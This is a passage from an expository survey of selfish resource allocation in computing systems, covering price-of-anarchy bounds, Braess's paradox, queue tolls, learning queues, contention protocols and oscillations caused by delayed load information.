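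For parallel servers, Haviv and Roughgarden (2006), in *The Price of Anarchy in an Exponential Multi-Server*, found another limit, which holds even close to saturation. If jobs choose without seeing the queues, the ratio of the selfish average delay to the planner's is at most the number of servers the planner would use. Their worst cases combine one fast server with several slow ones. Suppose 1,000 jobs a second arrive at a system with a fast server that can finish 1,001.1 a second and a slow one that can finish 1.1. The selfish jobs all pick the fast server, where they take 0.91 seconds on average. A job alone on the slow server would take just as long, so none would gain by switching. If a planner sends one job a second to the slow server, that job takes 10 seconds on average, but the other 999 take only 0.48. The overall average falls to 0.49 seconds, so moving a thousandth of the jobs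 cuts the average delay by almost half.

### Buying capacity instead of control

Even when the ratio has no limit, the total delay of selfish traffic can be bounded by comparing it with a larger volume of traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish nonatomic traffic never has a greater total delay than optimally routed traffic of twice the volume. This holds in any network whose delays are continuous and never fall as load rises. In the thousand-job example, the selfish total is 1,000 seconds, and the best total for 2,000 jobs is 1,750 seconds.

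The proof alters the delays so that each resource has its equilibrium delay at every load up to its equilibrium load, and its usual delay above that. Let C be the total delay at equilibrium. Under the altered delays, every route takes at least as long as it did at equilibrium, so twice the traffic has a total delay of at least 2C, however a planner routes it. On each resource, the alteration adds at most the equilibrium load times the equilibrium delay, which sums to C over all resources. Under the original delays, the total delay of the doubled traffic is therefore at least 2C − C = C.

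When queueing delays have the form 1/(u − x), the result means that doubling the capacity of every server and letting the agents choose works at least as well as keeping the old servers and routing every job optimally. An operator needs only money to double capacity, but optimal routing would require knowing the whole state of the system and having the power to overrule the agents.

Doubling capacity is not necessarily the cheaper option, and the comparison assumes that traffic stays the same after the upgrade. If faster service attracts more jobs, some of the gain disappears. The theorem can also fail when a few large agents must each send all their traffic along one route, although Roughgarden and Tardos prove a version of it for cases where no agent is too large and delays do not rise too steeply with load. Queues whose jobs retry until they succeed need a separate analysis. A partial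 upgrade may not bring even part of the benefit, because adding capacity in one place can slow everyone down.

### Braess's paradox

Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that adding a link to a network can make all its users slower. In a computing version, a thousand jobs each need two stages of work and can take either of two routes. On the first route, stage one runs on a server that takes x/1000 seconds when x jobs use it, and stage two always takes 1 second. On the second route, stage one always takes 1 second, and stage two runs on another server that takes x/1000 seconds. Selfish jobs split evenly between the routes, so each takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 seconds, which is also the best possible average.

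An engineer now adds an instant connection between the two routes, so that a job can use both x/1000 servers and avoid both fixed stages. The first job to switch finishes in about 1 second instead of 1.5. The others follow, because neither server ever takes longer than the fixed stage it replaces. Once all thousand jobs have switched, each server takes 1 second and every job takes 2. A job that went back to either old route alone would still take 2 seconds. If the engineer removes the connection, every job's time falls by a quarter, from 2 seconds to 1.5.

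With straight-line delays and nonatomic traffic, the 4/3 bound means removing links can cut the delay by at most a quarter. For steeper delays, Roughgarden describes networks with n junctions in which removing n/2 − 1 links cuts the delay by a factor of n/2. He also shows that no fast method can reliably detect the paradox unless P = NP, so an operator cannot count on finding the harmful links in a large network.

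Joel Cohen and Frank Kelly showed in 1990 that the effect also occurs in networks of queues. Suppose that two jobs arrive each second and split evenly between two routes, each with a queue that can serve 2.5 jobs a second and a fixed stage of 2 seconds. Each queue takes 1/(2.5 − 1) = 0.67 seconds, so a job takes 2.67 seconds in all. A new 1-second connection then lets jobs use both queues and skip both fixed stages. Jobs switch to it until the old and new routes are equally fast, which happens when each queue takes 1 second, so every job now takes 3 seconds instead of 2.67.

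Hisao Kameda and co-authors described similar paradoxes in distributed computers that can pass jobs to one another. Suppose two identical computers each receive 8 jobs a second and have capacity for 10. Without a connection, jobs take 0.5 seconds on average. Now suppose a link that takes 1 second to cross connects them, and each computer's jobs have a separate manager that minimises the average delay of those jobs alone. In equilibrium, each manager sends 2 jobs a second to the other computer. Both computers still handle 8 jobs a second, but a quarter of the jobs also spend a second on the link, so the average delay rises to 0.75 seconds. Each manager sends jobs away because, at the other computer, they mostly slow down the other manager's jobs rather than its own.

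### Fragile and sturdy worst cases

These examples are contrived, and some of the worst depend on exact ties. In the game with six resources, each agent takes 5 seconds at the bad equilibrium and would still take 5 seconds if it went back to its own resources. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any atomic congestion game that reaches the worst ratio for its class, every agent is indifferent between its choices in the equilibrium and in the optimum.

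Hill and colleagues use a stability margin, S, to measure how far a game is from a tie between agents' equilibrium choices and their parts in the optimum. S is the sum of the extra delays that agents would each suffer by switching alone to their part in the optimum, divided by the total delay at equilibrium. The smoothness bound then becomes λ/(1 − μ + S), or 1 if that is larger. For straight-line delays, the bound falls from 2.5 when S is 0 to 1.43 when S is 0.5, and to 1 when S is 1. If agents strongly prefer their current choices to their parts in the optimum, the outcome cannot be very wasteful. Hill and colleagues conclude that the worst equilibria need fine-tuning, are likely to be rare and may disappear if agents randomise between equally good choices.

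The six-resource game supports them. If one agent switches back to its own resources, which it can do without increasing its own delay, the other two can cut their delays from 5 seconds to 3 and from 6 to 4 by doing the same. All three soon reach the optimum of 2 seconds each. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the bad equilibrium has the highest potential of any outcome in this game, so learning that steadily lowers the potential leads away from it.

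But an equilibrium can be stable despite a tie. In the thousand-job example, servers A and B are equally fast at equilibrium, but if some jobs move to A, B becomes faster and they have a reason to return. Agents that learn will tend to reach this wasteful equilibrium, which has the worst ratio for its nonatomic class. The theorem about ties also applies only at the exact maximum ratio. Slowing the three links slightly in the six-resource game would make the bad equilibrium strict, with a ratio just under 5/2. However, Piliouras and colleagues argue that learning would seldom lead to equilibria of this kind either.

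Studies of more typical conditions find smaller losses. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved that with polynomial delays, the nonatomic price of anarchy approaches 1 in any network when traffic is very light or very heavy. With other delay functions, it can stay above 1 at every traffic level. Qiu, Yang and colleagues simulated internet-like networks and found that selfish routing came close to the lowest possible average delay but often overloaded particular links.

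The bounds can also be too optimistic, because they depend on assumptions about delay functions that real systems may not satisfy. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs a second of setup between jobs. Its delay with x jobs is 2x − 1 seconds, which is positive and rises with load, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the constant is negative. If a model allows such delay functions, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two agents and two options each. By contrast, adding a fixed delay to every job lowers the price of anarchy without changing anyone's choice or saving any time.

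A worst-case bound is most useful to a designer who does not yet know where the software will run. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, point out that the exact resources and the agents' options may be unknown at design time, so a guarantee has to cover every game that could arise. The bound also limits the possible benefit of central control. If many small agents share resources whose delays grow linearly with load, even a perfect central router cannot cut the total delay at equilibrium by more than a quarter. With a few large agents the limit is 60 per cent, and with nearly full queues there may be no limit. To find out how much a particular system loses, its operator has to measure the delays and loads and observe how the agents adapt.

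## What changes when agents have to queue?

In the models so far, the delay at a server has depended only on how many jobs use it. In a queue, it also depends on when jobs arrive, because each job waits for those ahead of it and delays those that arrive later. An agent that sees a long queue may decide the result is not worth the wait. Unfinished jobs also remain for the next round, so one bad round can cause delays in later ones.

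### Deciding whether to join

Naor (1969) set out the basic model in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*. Jobs arrive at random at a single server, on average λ of them per unit of time. The server takes them in order of arrival and can finish an average of μ per unit of time. (These rates are unrelated to the smoothness constants λ and μ of the previous section.) A finished job is worth R to its agent, and each unit of time in the system costs the agent C. An arriving agent sees how many jobs are already there, then either joins or leaves for good with nothing.

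An agent that finds i jobs ahead of it expects to spend (i + 1)/μ units of time in the system, so it joins if R is at least (i + 1)C/μ. Selfish agents therefore keep joining until the number of jobs in the system reaches Rμ/C, rounded down to a whole number. If μ = 1, λ = 0.8, R = 10 and C = 1, agents join until there are 10 jobs in the system. The tenth agent expects to spend 10 units of time there, so its expected gain is zero, but it joins because Naor assumes that indifferent agents do.

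This rule does not include the arrival rate λ, because an agent's own wait depends only on the jobs ahead of it. But joining the queue burdens later agents, which either wait longer or find the queue too long to join. This burden grows as more jobs arrive, so the best limit must depend on λ.

To find the best limit, let ρ = λ/μ. If agents stop joining at n jobs, the long-run probability of finding i jobs in the system is proportional to ρⁱ, for i from 0 to n. Welfare per unit of time is the total reward of the jobs that join minus the total cost of waiting:

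W(n) = λR(1 − pₙ) − C·L(n),

where pₙ is the probability that the system is full and L(n) is the average number of jobs in it. Naor showed that W rises to a single peak and then falls. Written out term by term, his condition for the limit n to be at least as good as n − 1 is

Rμ/C ≥ n + (n − 1)ρ + (n − 2)ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹.

A selfish agent's condition for taking the nth place has only the first term on the right, n. The other terms account for the effect on later arrivals. With ρ = 0.8, the right side is 8.19 for n = 4 and 11.55 for n = 5. Since Rμ/C is 10, the best limit is 4. A tenth place would be worth having only if Rμ/C were at least 32.1.

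| Most jobs allowed in the system | Share of arrivals that do not join | Average number in the system | Welfare per unit of time | Toll that produces this limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.2% | 0.85 | 5.05 | above 7, up to 8 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 1.22 | 5.39 | above 6, up to 7 |
| 4 | 12.2% | 1.56 | 5.46 | above 5, up to 6 |
| 5 | 8.9% | 1.87 | 5.42 | above 4, up to 5 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 2.97 | 4.85 | none |

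Selfish joining yields 4.85 per unit of time, about 11 per cent less than the best possible 5.46. Under the lower limit, more agents leave without service, but those that join spend an average of 2.2 units of time in the system instead of 3.8.

### What a toll does, and who gains

A toll charges an agent for the losses it causes others. In the example, any toll above 5 and up to 6 makes the fourth place worth taking but not the fifth, so selfish agents stop at the best limit by themselves. Welfare then reaches 5.46, including the toll revenue. At a toll of 5.5, agents pay about 3.86 per unit of time and keep 1.60, far less than the 4.85 they had without a toll. They gain only if the operator returns the money or spends it on something they value.

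An operator could instead close the queue whenever it holds four jobs, which would leave the whole 5.46 with the agents. This rule turns away agents that would rather wait, and Naor remarked that it would need careful explanation because it seems to go against common sense.

An operator that keeps the toll revenue has a reason to charge too much. In the example, revenue is highest at a toll of 8, which limits the system to two jobs and brings in 4.72 per unit of time. Naor proved that the revenue-maximising limit is never higher than the welfare-maximising one. Welfare at this toll is 5.05, which is still better than the 4.85 under free access.

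The loss from selfish joining depends heavily on how the arrival rate compares with the service rate. Gilboa-Freedman, Hassin and Kerner, in *The Price of Anarchy in the Markovian Single Server Queue*, measured it by the ratio of the best welfare to the selfish welfare, which is 1.13 in the example. They proved that the ratio is always below 2 if jobs arrive more slowly than the server can finish them, and their calculations put it below 1.49 for arrival rates up to 98 per cent of the service rate. If jobs arrive faster than that, the ratio has no upper bound. The queue cannot grow forever, since agents stop joining, but it is nearly always full, and waiting uses up almost all the reward of most jobs. If λ in the example rises from 0.8 to 2, selfish welfare falls from 4.85 to 0.99, while the best limit drops to two jobs and would yield 7.14.

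Naor's model gives every job the same value and leaves out the cost of collecting tolls. He argued that selfish joining would usually still be inefficient if rewards varied or service times followed another pattern. However, if the reward depended on the amount of traffic, the best policy could be to subsidize joining.

### When agents cannot see the queue

A program that sends a request to a remote server often cannot observe how many others are waiting. It must then decide whether to join using only the average delay, which is again 1/(μ − x) if jobs join at rate x. In the same example, all 0.8 jobs per unit of time join, because each takes 5 units of time on average and gains 5. Welfare is 0.8 × 5 = 4. If λ were 0.9 or more, agents would join at a rate of 0.9, the average delay would be 10, and their welfare would be zero.

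A planner who also cannot see the queue chooses x to maximise x(R − C/(μ − x)). The best rate is 0.684, which gives welfare of 4.68. Selfish agents who can see the queue achieve higher welfare, 4.85, because they join when it is short and stay away when it is long.

A toll of 6.84 brings the joining rate in the hidden queue to the level that maximizes welfare. At that rate an average job gains 6.84 before paying, so agents are indifferent between joining and leaving, and the toll collects the entire welfare of 4.68. A profit-seeking operator would therefore choose the same toll as a planner. In the visible queue their choices differ, because an agent that finds the server idle pays the same toll as one with several jobs ahead, and keeps a gain that the operator cannot collect.

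*Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (Edelson and Hilderbrand, 1975) compares the toll that maximises an operator's revenue with the socially best toll. If all customers value their time equally, the two are the same as long as the operator can charge a two-part tariff, with a fixed fee plus a charge for use. If customers value their time differently, the revenue-maximising toll can be higher than the socially best one, lower or the same. An operator that maximises revenue may therefore not set the best price when some jobs are more urgent than others.

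### Backlogs that carry over

An agent in Naor's model makes one decision and never returns. Network software usually has to resend a packet if a server rejects it. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) studies what happens when agents that have to retry learn which servers to use.

Each agent in the model is a queue of packets. At every step, queue i receives a new packet with probability λᵢ. Every queue that has a packet then sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Server j picks the oldest packet it has received and processes it successfully with probability μⱼ. All unprocessed packets go back to their queues. A queue learns only whether the server processed its own packet.

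The goal is stability, meaning that the expected number of waiting packets stays below some fixed level forever. A central scheduler can achieve this, apart from a technical exception for rates of exactly 1, if and only if

μ₁ + … + μₖ > λ₁ + … + λₖ

for every k up to the number of queues, with both lists of rates in descending order and missing servers counted as zero. Total capacity is not enough, because each queue can send only one packet per step. If a queue receives a packet every other step on average and every server succeeds a third of the time, the backlog grows however many servers there are.

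The earlier bounds for no-regret learning do not carry over to this model. They compare costs over many rounds of the same game, such as a daily commute where traffic jams clear overnight. Here, a collision leaves more packets for later rounds and changes which of them have priority, so each round depends on earlier ones. Small losses in each round can add up to a backlog that grows without limit, even if no agent has significant regret.

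Gaitonde and Tardos proved that no-regret queues remain stable if a central scheduler could handle the same packets with every server's success rate cut in half. The exact condition is that, for some η > 0 and every k,

½(1 − η)(μ₁ + … + μₖ) ≥ λ₁ + … + λₖ.

Each queue must also have low regret with high probability over sufficiently long periods, and must choose servers using only its past results and the ages of its packets, not the length of its backlog.

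The factor of two comes from two lower bounds on the number of old packets cleared. Suppose that over some period a server could have processed S packets and used X of those chances on old packets, so at least X old packets got through. A queue that still has old packets at the end of the period would have cleared at least S − X of its own if it had always used this server, because old packets have priority over newer ones. Since the queue has almost no regret, it must have cleared nearly that many anyway. Either X or S − X is at least S/2, so at least about S/2 old packets were cleared. The full proof adds up this argument over servers and queues, and shows that large backlogs tend to shrink.

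Giving priority to older packets is essential. If servers choose at random among the packets they receive, then for large n there are systems of n queues and n servers with spare capacity of order n^(1/3) in which backlogs grow without limit, even though every queue plays an equilibrium at each step. Many queues with little traffic send packets to the best servers, so a busy queue cannot get enough of its own packets through. When older packets have priority, the busy queue's packets age until they are served ahead of the others, which gives the other queues a reason to try slower servers.

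### The value of patience

Gaitonde and Tardos showed that the factor of two cannot be lower if the agents are merely no-regret learners. This is partly because these agents judge a server by its immediate results. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) gives an example with two queues that each receive 0.51 packets per step, and two servers, one that always succeeds and one that succeeds 49 per cent of the time.

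If both queues always use the fast server, each clears half a packet per step, slightly more than the 0.49 it would clear on the slow one, so neither has regret. But 1.02 packets arrive per step and only one leaves, so the backlog grows by 0.02 packets per step indefinitely.

Suppose one queue now sends a tenth of its packets to the slow server. The other queue keeps the fast server busy, so together they clear about 1.05 packets per step while both have backlogs, which is enough to keep them stable. The first queue also benefits, because it faces less competition in the long run and its packets have priority when they are older. Yet it has regret by the usual measure, which depends only on whether the fast server would have been better at each step, with the ages of all packets held fixed.

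Patient agents in this paper choose fixed probabilities of using each server to minimise the long-run growth of their own backlogs, given what the others do. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that every Nash equilibrium among these agents is stable if a central scheduler could keep the queues stable with every server's success rate divided by e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The example falls just outside this guarantee because its total capacity is only 1.46 times the arrival rate. However, the condition is designed for the worst case, so a system that fails it can still be stable.

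The worst case is a large symmetric system in which n queues choose at random among n equally good servers. When all queues have packets, the expected share of servers that receive at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This share is 75 per cent for two servers and 65 per cent for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, as n grows. Capacity must therefore exceed arrivals by a factor of up to 1.58 to make up for the idle servers. The theorem applies to equilibria in fixed strategies and does not establish whether agents that learn by trial and error would reach one.

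### Room for one packet

Real servers can usually hold a few packets until they are ready to process them. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives each server space for a single packet and drops the priority for older packets. When its space is free, a server accepts one of the packets that reach it, chosen at random, and rejects all others until it has successfully processed that one, trying repeatedly if necessary. A queue counts an attempt as successful as soon as a server accepts the packet.

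The extra space makes slow servers much more useful. A queue that receives a packet every other step can remain stable by alternating between two servers that each succeed a third of the time. Without the extra space, no number of these servers would keep the queue stable.

Abel and colleagues proved that no-regret queues are stable if total capacity is more than three times the total arrival rate and no queue receives packets at a rate of ½ or more. The proof has two cases. If every server has a packet to work on at least half the time, the servers use at least half their total capacity, and the total backlog falls. If some server is free more than half the time, a queue that always sent its packets there would get them accepted in about half of all steps. A queue with no regret does almost as well, which is enough to reduce a large backlog because the queue receives packets at a rate below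 ½.

| Model | Enough capacity for stability |
|---|---|
| Central scheduler, no buffers | μ₁ + … + μₖ > λ₁ + … + λₖ for every k |
| No-regret queues, oldest packet first | The same condition with every μ divided by 2, with some margin |
| Patient queues in equilibrium, oldest packet first | The same condition with every μ divided by 1.58 |
| No-regret queues, one-packet buffers, random choice | Total μ more than 3 times total λ, and every λ below ½ |

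The factor of three may not be the lowest possible. The proof requires only that the sum of λᵢ + λᵢ² over the queues is less than half the total capacity, so the factor falls towards two when each queue has little traffic. It cannot fall below two in general. A single queue that receives a packet every other step and spreads its packets at random over many equally slow servers has no regret, but needs about twice as much capacity as traffic. Even a perfect scheduler needs slightly more capacity than traffic in this model. With one queue and two servers that each succeed half the time, total capacity is one packet per step, but the arrival rate must be below 23/24 because both buffers are sometimes full.

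In simulations, the learning queues did better than the bound. Abel and colleagues used EXP3, an algorithm related to multiplicative weights for agents that see only the results of their own choices. With three equal queues and servers that succeeded 80, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, backlogs grew in proportion to time only when arrivals exceeded about 90 per cent of capacity. In 200 randomly generated systems of five queues and six servers, backlogs began to grow this way somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent of capacity. Otherwise identical systems without buffers needed more capacity, because the queues crowded onto the faster servers and used the slow ones less. The queues also settled close to a Nash equilibrium in every configuration the researchers tried, although no-regret learning does not guarantee this.

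### Waiting time as a price

In some systems, the same agents keep coming back, unlike packets, which leave once a server has processed them. Ride-hailing drivers finish one trip and look for another, and a fixed pool of software workers might do the same with computing tasks. *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2025) models a large, fixed population of such agents. Each agent moves through a cycle of states and actions, trying to maximize its reward per unit of time. Each action takes a fixed time, plus any wait for the resources it needs. Resources arrive at constant rates, and agents wait for a resource only if together they use all of its supply.

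Suppose 100 agents can each choose between two tasks. Task A pays 3 and task B pays 1, and each takes a minute to do. Task A also needs a slot on a special server, which supplies 20 slots a minute. If everyone wants task A, a queue forms. It grows until the wait for a slot reaches two minutes, because task A then pays 3 for three minutes of an agent's time, the same rate as task B. In equilibrium, 20 agents are doing task A, 40 are waiting for it and 40 are doing task B. Like a price, the wait discourages agents from using the scarce resource, which brings demand down to match supply.

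Courcoubetis and Dimakis proved that the equilibria of such systems are the solutions of a convex programme, an optimisation problem in which any local optimum is also a global one. If xⱼ is the rate at which agents take action j, rⱼ its reward and tⱼ the time it takes to carry out, the programme is to maximise

log(Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ) − Σⱼ tⱼxⱼ

without using any resource faster than it arrives. In the full model, agents must also enter each state as often as they leave it. The waiting times are the programme's Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the objective would rise if a resource were slightly more plentiful. In the example, with rates a and b per agent for the two tasks, the problem is to maximise log(3a + b) − a − b with a at most 0.2. The solution is a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, as before, and the multiplier is 2, the wait in minutes.

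An equilibrium therefore always exists, and if there are several, they all give the same average reward. Unlike in the hard congestion games described earlier, a fast algorithm can approximate an equilibrium. To study whether agents would reach one by themselves, Courcoubetis and Dimakis used replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If waiting times adjust immediately, this process converges to an equilibrium from any starting mix that includes all the strategies used in some equilibrium. They also showed that, under many other sensible learning rules, a population that starts near the set of equilibria stays near it.

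The result is weaker when waiting times change as slowly as strategies do. Agents that start near equilibrium stay near it, but the proof does not show that they converge. In a simulation based on New York taxi data, with the city divided into 64 regions, the best strategies took over the population, but waiting times kept oscillating for a long time because there were several equilibria.

Agents can converge to an inefficient outcome. In the example, the 100 agents earn a total of 100 per minute. A planner would assign 20 of them to task A, with no queue, and the other 80 to task B, for a total of 140. The 40 agents in the queue produce nothing while they wait, whereas money paid for access would go to someone else.

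Courcoubetis and Dimakis identify a case in which selfish agents do as well as a planner could. If actions take no time apart from waiting, the second term of the programme vanishes, and maximising the logarithm of total reward is the same as maximising total reward. Replicator dynamics then lead to a socially optimal set of actions. Payoffs are also proportionally fair, meaning no feasible change in the rates would increase the sum of the agents' percentage gains and losses. Waiting wastes nothing here because only the supply of resources limits output, so an agent taken out of the queue would have nothing more useful to do. The result is of little use to an operator whose agents have other productive work.

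### Retrying on a shared channel

Some resources, such as a shared radio channel, have no queue. A message on the channel gets through only if nobody else sends at the same time. In *Efficient contention resolution protocols for selfish agents*, Fiat, Mansour and Nadav (2007) asked whether selfish senders would ever back off after a collision. Nadav's thesis contains the full analysis.

In one model, n agents each have one message to send, and time is divided into equal slots. All agents know how many messages remain. Each agent wants to get its message through in as few slots as possible, and leaves once it succeeds. The polite rule is to send with probability 1/k when k agents remain. Under this rule, exactly one agent sends in more than a third of slots, so the total time grows only in proportion to n. With 100 agents, a message takes about 136 slots on average.

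It is not an equilibrium for every agent to be polite. If one of the 100 agents sends in every slot while the others remain polite, it succeeds as soon as the other 99 are all silent, which takes 2.7 slots on average. An agent also gains by deviating when there are only two. If both send half the time, each takes 2.5 slots on average, but an agent that always sends against a polite opponent takes an average of 2.

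If every agent sends all the time, no message gets through. This is an equilibrium with three or more agents, because the others still collide if one stops sending. It is not an equilibrium with two agents, because one can stay silent for a slot, let the other finish, and then have the channel to itself.

Messages do get through in another equilibrium. Suppose that each of two agents sends with probability q. An agent that always sends needs 1/(1 − q) slots on average. One that stays silent until the other succeeds needs 1/q slots, plus one for its own message. In equilibrium these times are equal, so q² + q = 1, which gives a q of about 0.62 and an average of 2.62 slots per agent. For larger numbers of agents, the thesis proves that exactly one symmetric equilibrium lets messages through if agents ignore how much time has passed. In it, each of the k remaining agents sends with a probability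 roughly proportional to 1/√k, much higher than the polite 1/k. The average wait for n agents is more than e^(√n − 1) slots. For 100 agents this is over 8,000 slots, compared with 136 under the polite rule.

A deadline changes the incentives because agents that care only about meeting it lose nothing by waiting while there is plenty of time, and a collision helps nobody. Nadav calculated the equilibrium for 20 agents with a deadline at slot 100. The agents sent with a probability close to the cooperative 1/20 until about 70 slots before the deadline, after which the probability rose rapidly to 1. The thesis includes a proof that if the deadline is more than 15n slots away, there is an equilibrium in which all n agents almost certainly succeed in time.

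Fiat and colleagues designed a protocol that sets a virtual deadline, at 100n slots, for n agents that have no deadline of their own. If three or more messages remain at the deadline, all the remaining agents send in every slot for a time exponentially long in n, so that nobody gets through. This threat makes the agents behave as if the deadline were real, and the probability that any of them misses it is exponentially small in n. The protocol needs no payments or outside enforcement, because an agent gains nothing by staying silent while the others block the channel. The average wait may still be very long, because there is a tiny chance of an enormous delay.

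That threat works only if agents lose nothing by sending. Christodoulou, Ligett and Pyrga point out in *Contention Resolution under Selfishness* that the protocol otherwise fails completely. An agent certain to collide would save power by staying silent, so it would have no reason to carry out its part of the punishment. The protocol also assumes that all the agents start together and each knows how many there are, which is seldom true of programs retrying requests to a busy server.

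Agents' attitudes to delay also affect how long they wait. Nadav compared equilibria in which agents again ignore how much time has passed. If each further slot of delay hurts an agent less than the one before, agents send with at least some fixed probability however many others remain, and the average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each further slot hurts more, the average wait in any such equilibrium grows only in proportion to the number of agents, although Nadav could prove existence only for two agents. Agents in the second case have more to lose from a long blockage, so they have a stronger reason to let others go first.

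## What happens when agents react to late or identical information?

By Rosenthal's theorem, agents that move one at a time and know the current loads eventually stop moving. Programs on a real network rarely meet either condition. Their load figures may be seconds or minutes old, and thousands of programs may read the same figures and respond at the same time. A server that looked idle when the figures went out may have a long queue by the time their jobs arrive.

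### Computational ecosystems

In the 1980s, physicists at Xerox began to study networks in which programs choose their own resources without a central scheduler. Huberman's *The Ecology of Computation* compared such programs to the members of a biological community. Huberman and Hogg set out a theory of these systems in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (1988), and in 1989 they ran computer simulations with Jeffrey Kephart. Hogg's *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (1995) defines a computational ecosystem as a large distributed system whose agents choose at different times, using local information that may be uncertain and delayed.

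Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the basic equation for two resources. Let f be the share of agents that use the first one. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average α times per unit of time, using load figures of age τ. Then

df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))],

where ρ is the probability that an agent which reconsiders will pick the first resource. The share f therefore always moves towards ρ, but ρ depends on what f was a time τ ago.

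Agents also misjudge payoffs. If G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs from the two resources and σ is the standard deviation of an agent's error about each, then

ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)],

where erf is a standard function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half. As σ approaches zero, every agent that reconsiders picks whichever resource appears better, however small the difference.

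### From a steady split to chaos

Suppose a thousand long-running programs share two identical servers, A and B. Each program reconsiders its choice every 10 seconds on average and moves, without error, to whichever server has the lower load. If the load figures are current, the programs settle at 500 on each server.

Now suppose the figures are 10 seconds old and A starts with 600 programs. Those that reconsider choose B, and soon each server has 500. But the figures still show A as the busier server for another 10 seconds, so programs keep leaving it. By the time the figures show an even split, A has 184 programs and B has 816. Programs then start to return to A, and they overshoot until B has 184. In general, the share on the emptier server falls to ½e^(−ατ) before it recovers.

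| Age of the figures (seconds) | Programs on the busier server at the peak | Length of a full cycle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | – |
| 1 | 548 | 4 |
| 5 | 697 | 17 |
| 10 | 816 | 30 |
| 30 | 975 | 73 |

Agents that make errors react less sharply to small differences, so they can tolerate some delay. Let g be the number of percentage points by which ρ falls when f rises by one point, measured at the balance between the two resources. A small disturbance dies out at any delay if g is below 1. If g is above 1, it dies out only if

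ατ < arccos(−1/g)/√(g² − 1).

In an example from Youssefmir and Huberman, agents reconsider once per unit of time on average (α = 1), σ is 0.25, and the payoffs are G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f). At the balance, g is about 3.4, so the swings start once the agents' information is more than about 0.57 time units old, a little over half the average time an agent waits before reconsidering.

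If extra users always make a resource worse, a single delay leads to regular swings. In this example, however, the first resource improves with use until about two-thirds of the agents are on it, as a shared cache might, and then gets worse. With a delay of 5, the swings become chaotic. The reason is easiest to see when the delay is so long that nearly all agents have responded to one set of figures before the next arrives. If half the agents use the first resource, it performs better than the second, so 97 per cent choose it next. It then becomes so crowded that almost none choose it. Once it is empty, the two resources perform equally well, so half the agents choose it again.

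This is a cycle of three steps. In 1975 the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that if a continuous rule turns one number into the next and has a cycle of length three, it also has cycles of every other length. Such a rule also has infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then separate, which mathematicians call Li–Yorke chaos. This chaos does not mean that most starting points behave erratically, since a regular cycle may still attract many of them.

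### Noise, variety and rewards

Larger errors in judging payoffs can stop the swings. With two identical servers, let c be the difference in payoff when everyone is on the same one, and suppose this difference falls linearly to zero as the load evens out. Then g is c/(σ√π), and the even split is stable at any delay if σ is more than about 0.56c. But agents that misjudge payoffs this badly also spread almost evenly over servers that are not equally good. In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, payoffs are equal when 75 per cent of the agents use the first resource, but errors of 0.25 already move the balance to about 70 per cent.

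Hogg and Huberman proposed a different remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). Agents occasionally reconsider their strategy as well as their choice of resource. One strategy might be to rely on information of a particular age. An agent picks each strategy with a probability equal to the share of the total payoff earned by the agents already using it, so successful strategies spread.

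Youssefmir and Huberman tested what happens when agents can switch among 100 strategies, whose information delays ranged from 5 to 45. At first, 99 per cent of the agents used a delay of 5, and the load swung chaotically. The swings died away as agents switched strategies, even though none of the other strategies used fresher information. Agents with information of different ages respond to different stages of a swing, so their moves partly cancel out.

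That calculation assumes an infinitely large population. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, the load was mostly steady but had random bursts of instability. While the load is steady, many mixtures of strategies work equally well, so rewards do not keep the agents at any one mixture. The mixture drifts until it can no longer prevent swings in the load, and then the rewards lead agents back to a mixture that can. In a simulation with 2,000 agents and three strategies, faster switching between strategies made the bursts shorter but more frequent.

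Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam also propose, in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, that an operator deliberately give some agents wrong information so that fewer of them react to the same figures.

### A forecast that everyone shares

Fresh information also leads agents to make bad choices if they all draw the same conclusion from it. The economist Brian Arthur showed this in 1994 with a problem about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, a hundred people decide whether to go. They enjoy it if no more than 60 come, and would rather have stayed home if more do. They all know the past attendance, but no forecast they all share can be right. If everyone expects 60 or fewer, everyone goes, and if everyone expects more, nobody does. Agents face the same problem with a server that has room for 60 jobs and takes no reservations.

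Arthur's simulated agents each had several forecasting rules and used whichever had worked best so far. Average attendance settled at about 60, although the weekly figure kept fluctuating. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) calls the stable average one of the most robust findings in this area, whereas the size of the fluctuations can depend heavily on the model's settings. Overload can still be frequent when average attendance equals capacity. If each person went with probability 0.6, independently of the others, more than 60 would turn up in about 46 per cent of weeks.

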